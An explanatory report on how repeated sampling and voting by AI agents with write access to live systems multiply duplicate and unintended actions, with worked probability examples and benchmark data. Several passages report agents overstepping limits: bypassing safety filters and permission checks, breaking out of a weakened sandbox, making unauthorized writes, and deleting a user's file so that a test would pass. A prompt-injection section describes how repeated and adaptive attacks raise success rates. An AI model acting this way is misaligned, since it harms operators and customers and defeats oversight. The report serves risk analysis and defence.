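# Risks of repeated sampling and voting for AI agents with write access to real systems

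## Repeated sampling, voting and write access: the basic ideas

Repeated sampling means drawing several outputs from a language model for the same task and then choosing among them, often by majority vote. It makes models more reliable on questions with one right answer, and it requires little beyond extra computing time, because the rejected outputs are only text. Developers now use the same method with agents, which are language models that can act through other software to send email, change customer records, move money or delete files. An agent may already have completed the task in an attempt that the vote rejects, and the changes it made remain after the vote. The number of changes made to the outside system before the vote therefore matters, as well as how well the vote picks.

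Suppose a company's support agent has to add a $40 credit to one customer's account and email the customer a confirmation. The operator wants a dependable result, so they run the agent five times.

### How an agent acts

On its own, a language model only produces output such as text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains how that output leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model responds to a task with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software carries out the request, such as a database query or a call to an email service, and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses the result to produce its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The software that runs this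 loop is called the harness. One complete attempt at a task, from instruction to final report, is called a run.

The support agent might first look up the customer and then check the account balance. Both calls are reads, which fetch information and change nothing. Adding the credit and sending the email are writes, tool calls that change something outside the model. The change a write makes is its effect. Agents in business software have many tools of both kinds. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark of 507 office tasks in five settings, with a total of 66 write tools and 97 read tools. In the retail setting, 16 of the 33 tools were write tools.

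An operator can't always tell from a tool's label which kind it is. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has four optional labels that a provider can use to mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to call again with the same arguments, or as reaching outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the labels are missing, the standard's default is to assume that the tool may write, may destroy data and may not be safe to repeat. But many providers leave the labels out, some harnesses apply the defaults loosely, and a dishonest provider can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. The standard's maintainers therefore treat the labels as hints and rely on other controls for firm guarantees.

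Whether a write can be undone also depends on where its effect is stored. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates local state, meaning files and processes on the agent's own machine, from remote state, which an outside service holds. An operator can keep local state in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of a computer, and restore it to an earlier point. Remote state belongs to the service's provider, who may offer no way to reverse a change, and rewinding the agent's conversation doesn't undo a database update. If the billing system and the email service are remote, as they usually are, both of the support agent's writes change remote state.

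### Why the same agent acts differently on the same input

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

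Hosted models usually don't give identical output every time, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines drew 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect the results,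 all 1,000 completions were identical, though generation was slower.

An agent passes many such forks in one run, and each tool call affects what follows. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much runs diverge when the model's output is the only source of variation. Six models carried out 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, runs scored 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments. With vague requests, the score for arguments fell to 0.52. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

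Lowering the temperature reduces variation more in some models than in others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this with five runs on each of 20 questions. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 70B still produced 2.3 distinct action sequences per question and GPT-5 produced 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced only one.

Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, and calls them benign. That is fair when each run is judged alone, but the differences can cause problems when several runs act on one system. For example, two confirmation emails with different wording may each be correct, yet a filter that looks for exact duplicates will let both through.

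### Voting and best-of-N

Repeated sampling uses this variation. If a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, the most common answer among many samples is likely to be right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic and commonsense questions. It samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples per question, it raised one large model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

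Best-of-N selection uses a score instead of a vote count. The model produces N outputs, and a separate check, such as a second model or a set of software tests, rates each one and keeps the best. Unlike a vote, a good scorer can choose a good answer that appears only once over a bad one that appears more often.

Voting also requires answers that software can match with one another. Wang and colleagues limit their method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, but an agent's final response does not come from one. In Yagubyan's tests, fewer than 5% of final responses matched exactly, even when the runs had called the same tools in the same order. Voting over runs therefore requires comparing something coarser, such as the amount credited, or letting a judge model choose.

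### Two ways to score repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed; *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced it as a measure of reliability. For a single task on which each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For an agent with an 80% success rate, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 32.8%. Pass@5 suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt and the rest can be discarded, while pass^5 suits a service desk, where customers expect the same request to work every time.

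To estimate pass^k and pass@k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The tester then averages each estimate over the tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs and in all 20 runs on 47.53% of tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of single runs; it solved 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. If Claude's runs were independent and had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. It does so on nearly half because it almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost never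 on others. This tendency for runs to fail on the same tasks, called error correlation, also makes voting less reliable, because the failed runs can outvote the correct ones.

Another problem with applying these scores to a live system is that the benchmark resets its databases before every attempt, so no run is affected by what another did. A real billing system is not reset between runs. A high pass@5 there does not show what the unsuccessful runs changed, and a perfect pass^5 means that all five runs made their writes.

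### Three places where repetition enters

Action voting repeats a single decision. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents that operate web browsers. At each step the model proposes N candidate actions, a helper model groups those that mean the same thing, and the harness executes only the action with the most votes. A run of ten steps with ten candidates per step produces 100 proposals and ten executed actions. The harness never executes the other 90, so the outside system receives the same number of writes as it would from one ordinary run.

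In whole-run voting, an agent attempts the entire task several times before one attempt is chosen. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge model selects among several complete attempts at a desktop task, which raised GPT-5's success rate by 7.3 percentage points. "Voting" is a little loose as a term for this, but whether a judge or a majority decides, every run has already finished its work. A shared live system therefore receives the writes from every run, including those that weren't chosen.

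Parallel runs can also interfere with each other. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, give the example of one run deleting an item that others still need. Those runs then find the item missing, so their results no longer show what each would have achieved alone. Reads don't cause this problem and can safely happen in parallel.

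Retrying happens after a failure, when the harness repeats one call or the operator restarts the run. It involves only one attempt at a time and no choice between candidates, but it can still duplicate a write, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. A billing service may record a credit and then lose the connection before it can confirm. If the harness sends the request again, the service may create a second credit unless it can recognize the repeat, which is the purpose of an idempotency key. Restarting a whole run carries a similar risk. Li, Ko and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid writes, so a new attempt may start from records that the failed one has already changed.

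For a task that needs w writes, and assuming that a completed run makes exactly those, the numbers compare as follows.

| Form of repetition | What repeats | Writes that reach a shared live system |
|---|---|---|
| Action voting, N candidates per step | The choice of the next action | w |
| Whole-run voting, N completed runs | The whole task | N × w |
| Retry after a failure | The failed call or run | w, plus whatever the failed attempts wrote |

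### Which effects can be undone

How much an extra write matters depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, which can also be used for repeated runs with some adjustment.

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it happens once or many times. Setting a customer's postal address to a given value is idempotent because the fifth request leaves the record as the first did. (Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for reads that change nothing.) A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent that creates a file can delete it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later step can reach an acceptable state with some loss, as when an agent cancels a ticket it has booked and pays the fee. An irreversible action is one that no later step can undo. Sending an email is irreversible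 because a correction doesn't remove the first message from the recipient's inbox. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction.

The first class, idempotence, is about repeating an action, while the other three are about undoing it, so an action can belong to the first class and one of the others. Deleting the only copy of a file is idempotent, because deleting it again changes nothing, but it is also irreversible. An operator who checks only whether a tool is safe to repeat will miss that a single mistaken call can do permanent damage.

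Zhai and colleagues apply their classes to users who change their minds halfway through a task. They show that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new wishes, no algorithm can avoid the burden of putting it right. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new wishes. A losing run leaves the operator in much the same position, with effects that conflict with the chosen result. A better voting rule can't reduce that burden after the writes have gone out. Tools with a built-in way to undo their effects can reduce it, and so can holding back the irreversible steps until the choice is made.

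## How extra runs multiply unintended actions

Suppose the operator runs the support agent five times on the live billing system, and every run works correctly. Each run adds a $40 credit and sends one confirmation email. The customer ends up with $200 of credit and five emails instead of the intended $40 and one email. All five reports agree, so the vote is unanimous despite the $160 overpayment.

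Now suppose one run picks the wrong customer, perhaps because two customers share a name. The vote goes four to one for the correct report. By then, the right customer has received $160 of credit in the billing system and four emails, and the wrong customer has received a $40 credit and an email about it. The voting procedure does not reverse the wrong customer's credit.

The operator can predict the number of duplicates before starting. If N correct runs each make the w writes a task needs, (N − 1) × w writes are surplus. Here that is eight writes, made up of four credits and four emails. Mistakes such as the stranger's credit happen by chance, so the operator can only estimate how likely they are. They also need a different remedy, because a filter that removes duplicates would miss the stranger's credit, which is the only one on that account.

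### The chance of at least one mistake

Let p be the chance that a single run makes an unintended write, and assume for simplicity that no run makes more than one. The expected number of unintended writes over N runs is Np. If p is 1% and a company handles 1,000 tasks a day, it should expect about 10 unintended writes a day with one run per task and about 50 with five.

The operator may also want to know how many tasks will suffer at least one. A single run avoids a mistake with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

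chance of at least one unintended write = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each run independently has a probability p = 1% of taking an unintended action, the probability that at least one of N runs does so is 4.9% for N = 5 and 18.2% for N = 20. It passes 50% at N = 69. When Np is small, this probability is close to Np, because two runs rarely make mistakes on the same task.

The formula for pass@k also gives the chance that at least one of k runs is harmful, if harmful runs are counted in place of successful ones. Extra runs raise this chance in the same way that they raise the chance of at least one success.

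Longer tasks also have a higher p, the chance that a single run makes at least one wrong write. If each write has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, p is about 1% for a run with ten writes, before the operator adds any extra runs.

### When runs fail on the same tasks

These figures change if errors are correlated across runs. In the extreme case, every run makes the mistake on 1% of tasks and no run makes it on the other 99%. For example, an instruction might name a customer without saying which of two accounts to use, and the agent might always choose the wrong one. The chance that a random task is affected is then 1% whether there are one, five or twenty runs, but each affected task has one bad effect per run.

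Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe such partial correlation. It gives each task its own chance of a mistake, q, and treats the runs on that task as independent once q is fixed. Across tasks, q follows a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average of q is a / (a + b), which has to equal p. The correlation between two runs on the same task is 1 / (a + b + 1). For p = 1% and a correlation of 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so most tasks have almost no chance of a mistake and a few almost always go wrong.

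The chance that all N runs avoid a mistake is then a product of N factors:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

The chance that all five runs are clean is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9967 × 0.9975 × 0.998, or about 0.977, which leaves a 2.3% chance of at least one mistake. Each factor is the chance that the next run is clean, given that every earlier run was. The factors rise because each clean run is evidence that the task is one of the safe ones. After one clean run, for example, the chance of a mistake in the next falls from 1% to 0.5%.

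| With p = 1% | Independent runs | Correlation 0.5 | Same 1% of tasks every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistake, N = 5 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one mistake, N = 20 | 18.2% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Expected number per task, N = 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average number on an affected task, N = 5 | 1.02 | 2.2 | 5 |

The expected number is the same in all three cases because averages add whether or not the runs are correlated. If each mistake is a $40 credit to the wrong account, the company loses an average of $2 per task at N = 5 in every column. Correlation matters more when the first mistake does most of the harm. Once one run has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, a second copy adds little harm, so the chance of at least one leak matters more to an operator worried about leaks. Correlation lowers that chance, but it also makes the vote less effective.

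### When one run changes what another run reads

All three cases assume that each run has the same chance of a mistake whatever the other runs do. This assumption fails when runs share a live system, because each run can read what the others have written.

Suppose the five runs happen one after another. The second run looks up the account and finds a $40 credit with today's date. The agent may conclude that the job is done and stop, which is the best outcome. It may add a second credit because the instruction told it to add one. Or it may take the first credit for an error and reverse it. The instruction is the same, but the first run changed the account, so the second run's answer is no longer another sample from the same situation.

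Interference can also spread a mistake. If the first run credits $400 by accident, later runs may treat that entry as a sign of what the company wants. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of a mistake if all earlier runs were clean and a 50% chance (a figure invented for illustration) if any earlier run made one. Over five runs, the chance of at least one mistake is still 4.9%, because the higher rate applies only after a first mistake. But the expected number of mistakes nearly doubles, from 0.05 to about 0.099. The expected number is Np under any correlation that comes from the tasks themselves, but not when the runs influence one another.

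Simultaneous runs cause a different problem, which database engineers call a lost update. Suppose the account holds $100 and the agent's tool reads the balance, then writes a new one. Two runs both read $100, calculate $140 and write it back. Each reports success, but the balance shows one credit instead of two. With five runs, the final balance could be anything from $140 to $300 in steps of $40, depending on timing. In this example, the lost update happens to hide the duplicates. If the runs were making different changes to one record, such as a new address and a new phone number, one run could erase the other's work. The emails don't overwrite one another, so the customer still receives one from every run.

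Resetting the agent's own computer between runs doesn't solve this, because it doesn't undo changes to remote systems. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the operator restores only the local files, a second run starts with a clean folder but with the database as the first run left it.

Giving every run its own copy of everything would make the runs independent again, but real systems are often hard to copy. Few companies can duplicate a payment provider, for example, as easily as a developer duplicates a code folder. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), which reviews ways for agents to practice outside the real world, lists online services and users' own environments among the things that are hard to replicate in batches.

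### How often agents make unintended writes

The calculation requires a value for p. Published rates range from below 0.01% to above 50%, mainly because researchers count different things on different tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is the closest match to the support agent. The researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They listed the writes the user had authorized for each task, and software compared that list with the writes the agent made. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorized write. In about half of those runs, the effect was visible outside the workspace, as when an agent replied to the wrong customer. The rate of runs with unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of the tasks.

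The rate is probably lower on routine work, because every task in the benchmark contains a trap, such as two emails with the same subject or an internal ticket linked to a customer's message. The benchmark also defines unauthorized writes strictly. An agent that answers the customer and then comments on the linked ticket has made an unauthorized write, even if a manager would have welcomed the comment. If only writes visible outside the workspace count, the rate falls to 7.6%. Three human reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 of the writes they checked, and the majority agreed with the software on 72 of those 78.

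The risk in the study also varied widely between tasks. Agents made an unauthorized write in 38.8% of runs on the 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and in 8.4% of runs on the rest. Applying the formula for independent runs to the overall rate of 15.2% gives a 56% chance of at least one affected run in five. Applying it to each group's rate separately and averaging the results gives 48%. Both methods give an expected 0.76 affected runs out of five. The true chance of at least one affected run is likely to be lower than 48%, since tasks within each group also differ. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so the data don't measure how often an agent would repeat the same mistake.

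A correct result is weak evidence that a run had no unintended effects. In the same study, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made an unauthorized write. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a far larger overlap among coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench*, on tasks built to produce it. They started with ordinary coding tasks and had a model reword each one up to five times, until an agent both completed the task and caused a particular harm, such as deleting an unrelated file. They kept the 150 best examples and gave them to four stronger models that had not been used to build the test. These models completed 95.1% of the tasks. In 58.2% of all cases, they both completed the task and caused the harm.

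The 58.2% can't be used as p for ordinary coding work because Chen and colleagues chose the tasks for the harm they caused. Human reviewers also judged 16% of a sample of the tasks to be flawed. In one example relevant to repetition, a user asked for a script that appends one file to another and can run several times without adding the same text twice. The agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. A test that checked only the merged file would have passed, even though the user had lost the contents of a file they never asked anyone to change.

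Newer models can do much better on such tests. In one test, the sandbox was deliberately weakened, and escaping it was the only way to solve most tasks. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

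Rates from everyday use are lower still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in rare cases during monitored internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it started further agents with permission checks turned off. In each case it was trying to finish the user's task. Such behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure leaves out simpler errors such as crediting the wrong customer. The rate per run would also be higher, because a completion usually means one response from the model and a run can contain many.

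Higher success rates may not mean a lower p. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing whole tasks. The trained model completed more tasks, but when both versions faced the same situation, it chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases in a coding test and 42.8% in a simple grid game. It was stronger at recovery, choosing the better step about two-thirds of the time after the researchers inserted a wrong action. An agent that recovers well can reach the right final state after several wrong actions, but this is less useful when one of those actions was a bank transfer. Zhu and colleagues single out financial and database operations as a concern for this reason. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models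 may behave differently.

### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

Unintended actions can come from attackers as well as from the agent's own mistakes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The instructions might be to forward private messages or send a payment.

Whole-run voting helps this attacker because if five runs read the same hostile email, one message gives the attacker five attempts. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't try many times, since repeated attempts make detection more likely. An operator who repeats the run removes that obstacle. One success can also be enough. If a single run sends the customer list to the attacker, the attacker still has the list even though the four normal reports win the vote.

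Tests that repeat the same attack are the best guide to this situation, because all the runs read the same text. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one in its *Technical Blog* in January 2025. CAISI staff tried each of five attacks 25 times on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the attacks must have differed greatly, with some failing repeatedly. This is the correlated case from the table above, with a much higher p.

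*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that an attacker who makes ten different attempts will succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one who sends the same prompt ten times. The model tested was tiny, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it followed the hostile instruction most of the time anyway. The exact percentages are therefore probably less useful than the finding that trying new prompts helps an attacker more than repeating one.

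AI companies now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The table compares some of these rates with those expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the single-attempt rate. The attempts in the company tests can involve different attacks, so the published rates describe an attacker who keeps trying better than they describe five runs that read the same email.

| Model tested | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent | Source |
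|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% at 25 | over 99.9% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% | Anthropic |

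Every measured rate is lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and the gap is widest when there are many attempts. For Opus 4.6, a beta-binomial model with a correlation of about 0.4 would reproduce both figures, so the 0.5 in the earlier example is plausible. At 15 attempts or fewer, the independent formula overestimates the rate by much less, so an operator who plans five or ten runs can use it as a slightly pessimistic estimate.

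Recent models are far more resistant, but the type of task still matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a screen, 78.6% of attacks eventually succeeded, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 had a similar pattern at lower rates. Its attack success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% for screen use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. Among other companies' models on the same benchmark, the lowest rate at 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

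A low score also depends on which attacks the testers used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on the general benchmark was 2.0% at 15 attempts. The same model scored 4.8% on a later version of that benchmark, which had new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks.

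Attackers who adjust their text after each failure do much better than tests with fixed attacks suggest. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks. The original attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacks could change over as many as 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Attacks that aimed to change something in an application succeeded less often than attacks that only aimed to alter the agent's answer. The rates were 7.90% versus 40.57% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 28.52% versus 81.43% against GPT-5.5.

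CAISI helped analyze more than 250,000 attack attempts from a public contest, in which over 400 participants found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Incidents on real systems

Single agents with write access have done damage in many publicly reported cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded the severity of failures that developers had reported on GitHub. In 48 of them, an agent caused a direct financial loss, mostly by setting up more computing resources than the job needed. Extra runs would easily multiply such losses. If one run rents an oversized server and leaves it on, five runs can rent five, and the company pays for all of them until someone notices.

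*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files. In 44% of them the agent wrote something harmful, for example by replacing real source code with placeholder text. In 39% it deleted files, sometimes an entire drive. The remaining 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords, which can't be made secret again once someone has read them. In 42% of the reports the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Giving each run its own copy of the project folder would not have been enough to contain that harm.

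Few documented incidents involve an operator who deliberately ran the same task several times on a live system and then took a vote. The totals in these two collections don't separate single runs from repeated ones, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many runs ended without a report. The evidence that voting multiplies harm therefore comes mainly from arithmetic and measured rates for single runs. Direct records of accidents may be scarce partly because most repeated sampling still happens in benchmarks and sandboxes, where a reset removes the effects. Duplicates are also easy to miss, since each of the five credits looks normal in the billing records and a customer who receives $200 instead of $40 has little reason to complain.

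## What a majority vote can and cannot prevent

Action voting can stop a mistaken write because the harness counts the votes before it executes anything. Whole-run voting takes place after the writes have happened, so it can only improve the choice among reports of them. Both methods choose less reliably when voters make the same mistake, and measurements suggest that repeated samples from one model often do.

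### Voting on the next action

Lee and colleagues tested browser agents that ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and had eight tools for actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step, a helper model grouped equivalent proposals and the harness executed one from the largest group. The table gives the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | GoBrowse |
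|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% | 87.8% |

On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 software-graded tasks, the agent completed about four more tasks per hundred with ten proposals per step than with one. Raising the number to twenty added nothing. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, the agent did worse with every increase, though Lee and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the individual figures are noisy. Twenty proposals per step also used about 20 times as many tokens as one.

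The table shows completion rates. Lee and colleagues did not count wrong clicks or unintended purchases, so it doesn't show how many bad writes the vote stopped.

They also tried an arbiter, a further call to the same model that reads the page and the candidate actions and picks one. With five proposals per step, the arbiter raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%. It tended to do harm when the proposals already agreed. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery store. Nine of the ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct, but the arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples", and the run failed. The agent succeeded in 35.0% of tasks where the arbiter overruled a strong majority at least once, and in 46.9% of the rest. Longer tasks give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority and the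 agent more chances to fail, so the arbiter's choices may not explain the whole gap.

Lee and colleagues' method, CATTS, executes the most popular action when the vote margin is wide and calls the arbiter when it is narrow. The margin is the largest group's share of the vote minus the second largest group's share, so a 9–1 split has a margin of 0.8 and a 5–4–1 split has a margin of 0.1. With the best cutoff, CATTS completed 47.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Its average over all the cutoffs tried was 45.6%, which is the fairer figure because Lee and colleagues picked the best cutoff on the same tasks.

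An operator with write access could use the vote margin in a way that Lee and colleagues didn't test. The harness could let a lookup go ahead on a 4–3–3 split, since a wrong lookup does little harm, but hold a $40 credit unless the margin is wide. This might delay fewer writes than one would expect, because on about 42% of the steps in the WebArena-Lite tests, more than nine-tenths of the proposals were for the same action.

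### When one intention has many spellings

Suppose the support agent makes ten proposals for its next step. Each would credit a customer and attach a short note. Six would credit the right customer, but they use three different wordings of the note, two proposals for each. The other four would credit a different customer with the same name, and their notes are identical. If the software counts only exact matches, the correct votes are split and the wrong customer wins with four votes against two, two and two, a problem called vote splitting. If the software ignores the note, the right customer wins six to four.

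On GoBrowse, Lee and colleagues found that success without grouping fell from 83.3% with one proposal to 80.1% with 32. Grouping raised success from 83.3% to 84.5% with eight proposals, but only from 81.8% to 82.1% with 16, which is still lower than with a single proposal. Grouping therefore fixes only part of the problem. They suspect that vote splitting also caused the decline on Online-Mind2Web, but the harness was already grouping proposals there, so either the helper model missed many equivalent proposals or something else went wrong as well.

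Grouping proposals too loosely is worse for an agent with write access. A helper model that treats the difference between $40 and $400 as trivial, or merges two customers with the same name, turns a disagreement into a false majority. Lee and colleagues instruct their helper model to keep proposals separate when it is unclear whether they match, and it compares only proposals of the same type that act on the same part of the page. For payments and record changes, ordinary code can require an exact match on the customer number, amount and currency, so a model only has to compare the free text.

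The free text is still a risk because the harness executes one member of the winning group, and the vote does not check that member's exact wording. For example, five drafts of a confirmation email may be grouped as meaning the same thing even though one quotes an internal remark about the customer. The vote does not prevent the harness from sending that draft.

### The case for voting

The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose each of n voters (an odd number) faces a yes-or-no question and errs with probability e, independently of the others. The majority errs only if more than half of them do:

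chance that the majority errs = the sum of C(n, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n − j) over every j greater than n/2

If each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong and the votes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three votes, 0.86% with five, and about 0.03% with eleven. Few other methods reduce errors more than tenfold for five times the computation, and voting works without a better model or access to the model's internals.

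In action voting, this is the chance that the harness executes the wrong action. In whole-run voting, it is only the chance that the operator accepts the wrong report. The chance that at least one of the five runs has made the mistake is 41%.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. This can happen even when an agent's average accuracy is above 50%, because the agent can be right on most tasks and still be wrong more often than not on particular ones.

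*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes voting when all the voters are samples from one model. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. The study tested 13 open models with up to 30 samples per question. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems. Voting closed almost none of that gap. The prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, which lowers accuracy, but this limit on voting doesn't depend on the prompt. If an ambiguous instruction leads 60% of samples to the wrong account, a vote of five picks the wrong account 68% of the time, and a vote of 21 does so 83% of the time.

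### When voters make the same mistakes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error that remains however many voters there are. Their model gives each voter a hidden score on each case:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is the same for all voters on a case and represents whatever makes that case misleading to everyone. ε is separate for each voter. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and a voter is right if their score falls below a cutoff. A cutoff of Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, makes each voter right with probability p. The correlation between two voters' scores is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1.

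When there are very many voters, half of them have an ε below zero and half above, so the individual parts cancel out. The majority is then right exactly when √ρ × W is below the cutoff, which gives:

error of an unlimited majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For voters that are 90% accurate, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. If ρ is 0.58, dividing 1.28 by √ρ gives 1.68, and W exceeds that value in 4.6% of cases. The table also includes results for five voters, calculated from the same model.

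| Voters who are 90% accurate | Independent | ρ = 0.58 | ρ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a second voter errs, if the first one did | 10% | 38% | 61% |
| Majority error with 5 voters | 0.86% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Majority error with unlimited voters | 0% | 4.6% | 8.1% |

At ρ = 0.84, the fifth voter and the five-hundredth are almost equally useless. (This ρ describes hidden scores, so it runs higher than the correlation between the mistakes themselves that the beta-binomial model uses. For these voters, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between mistakes.)

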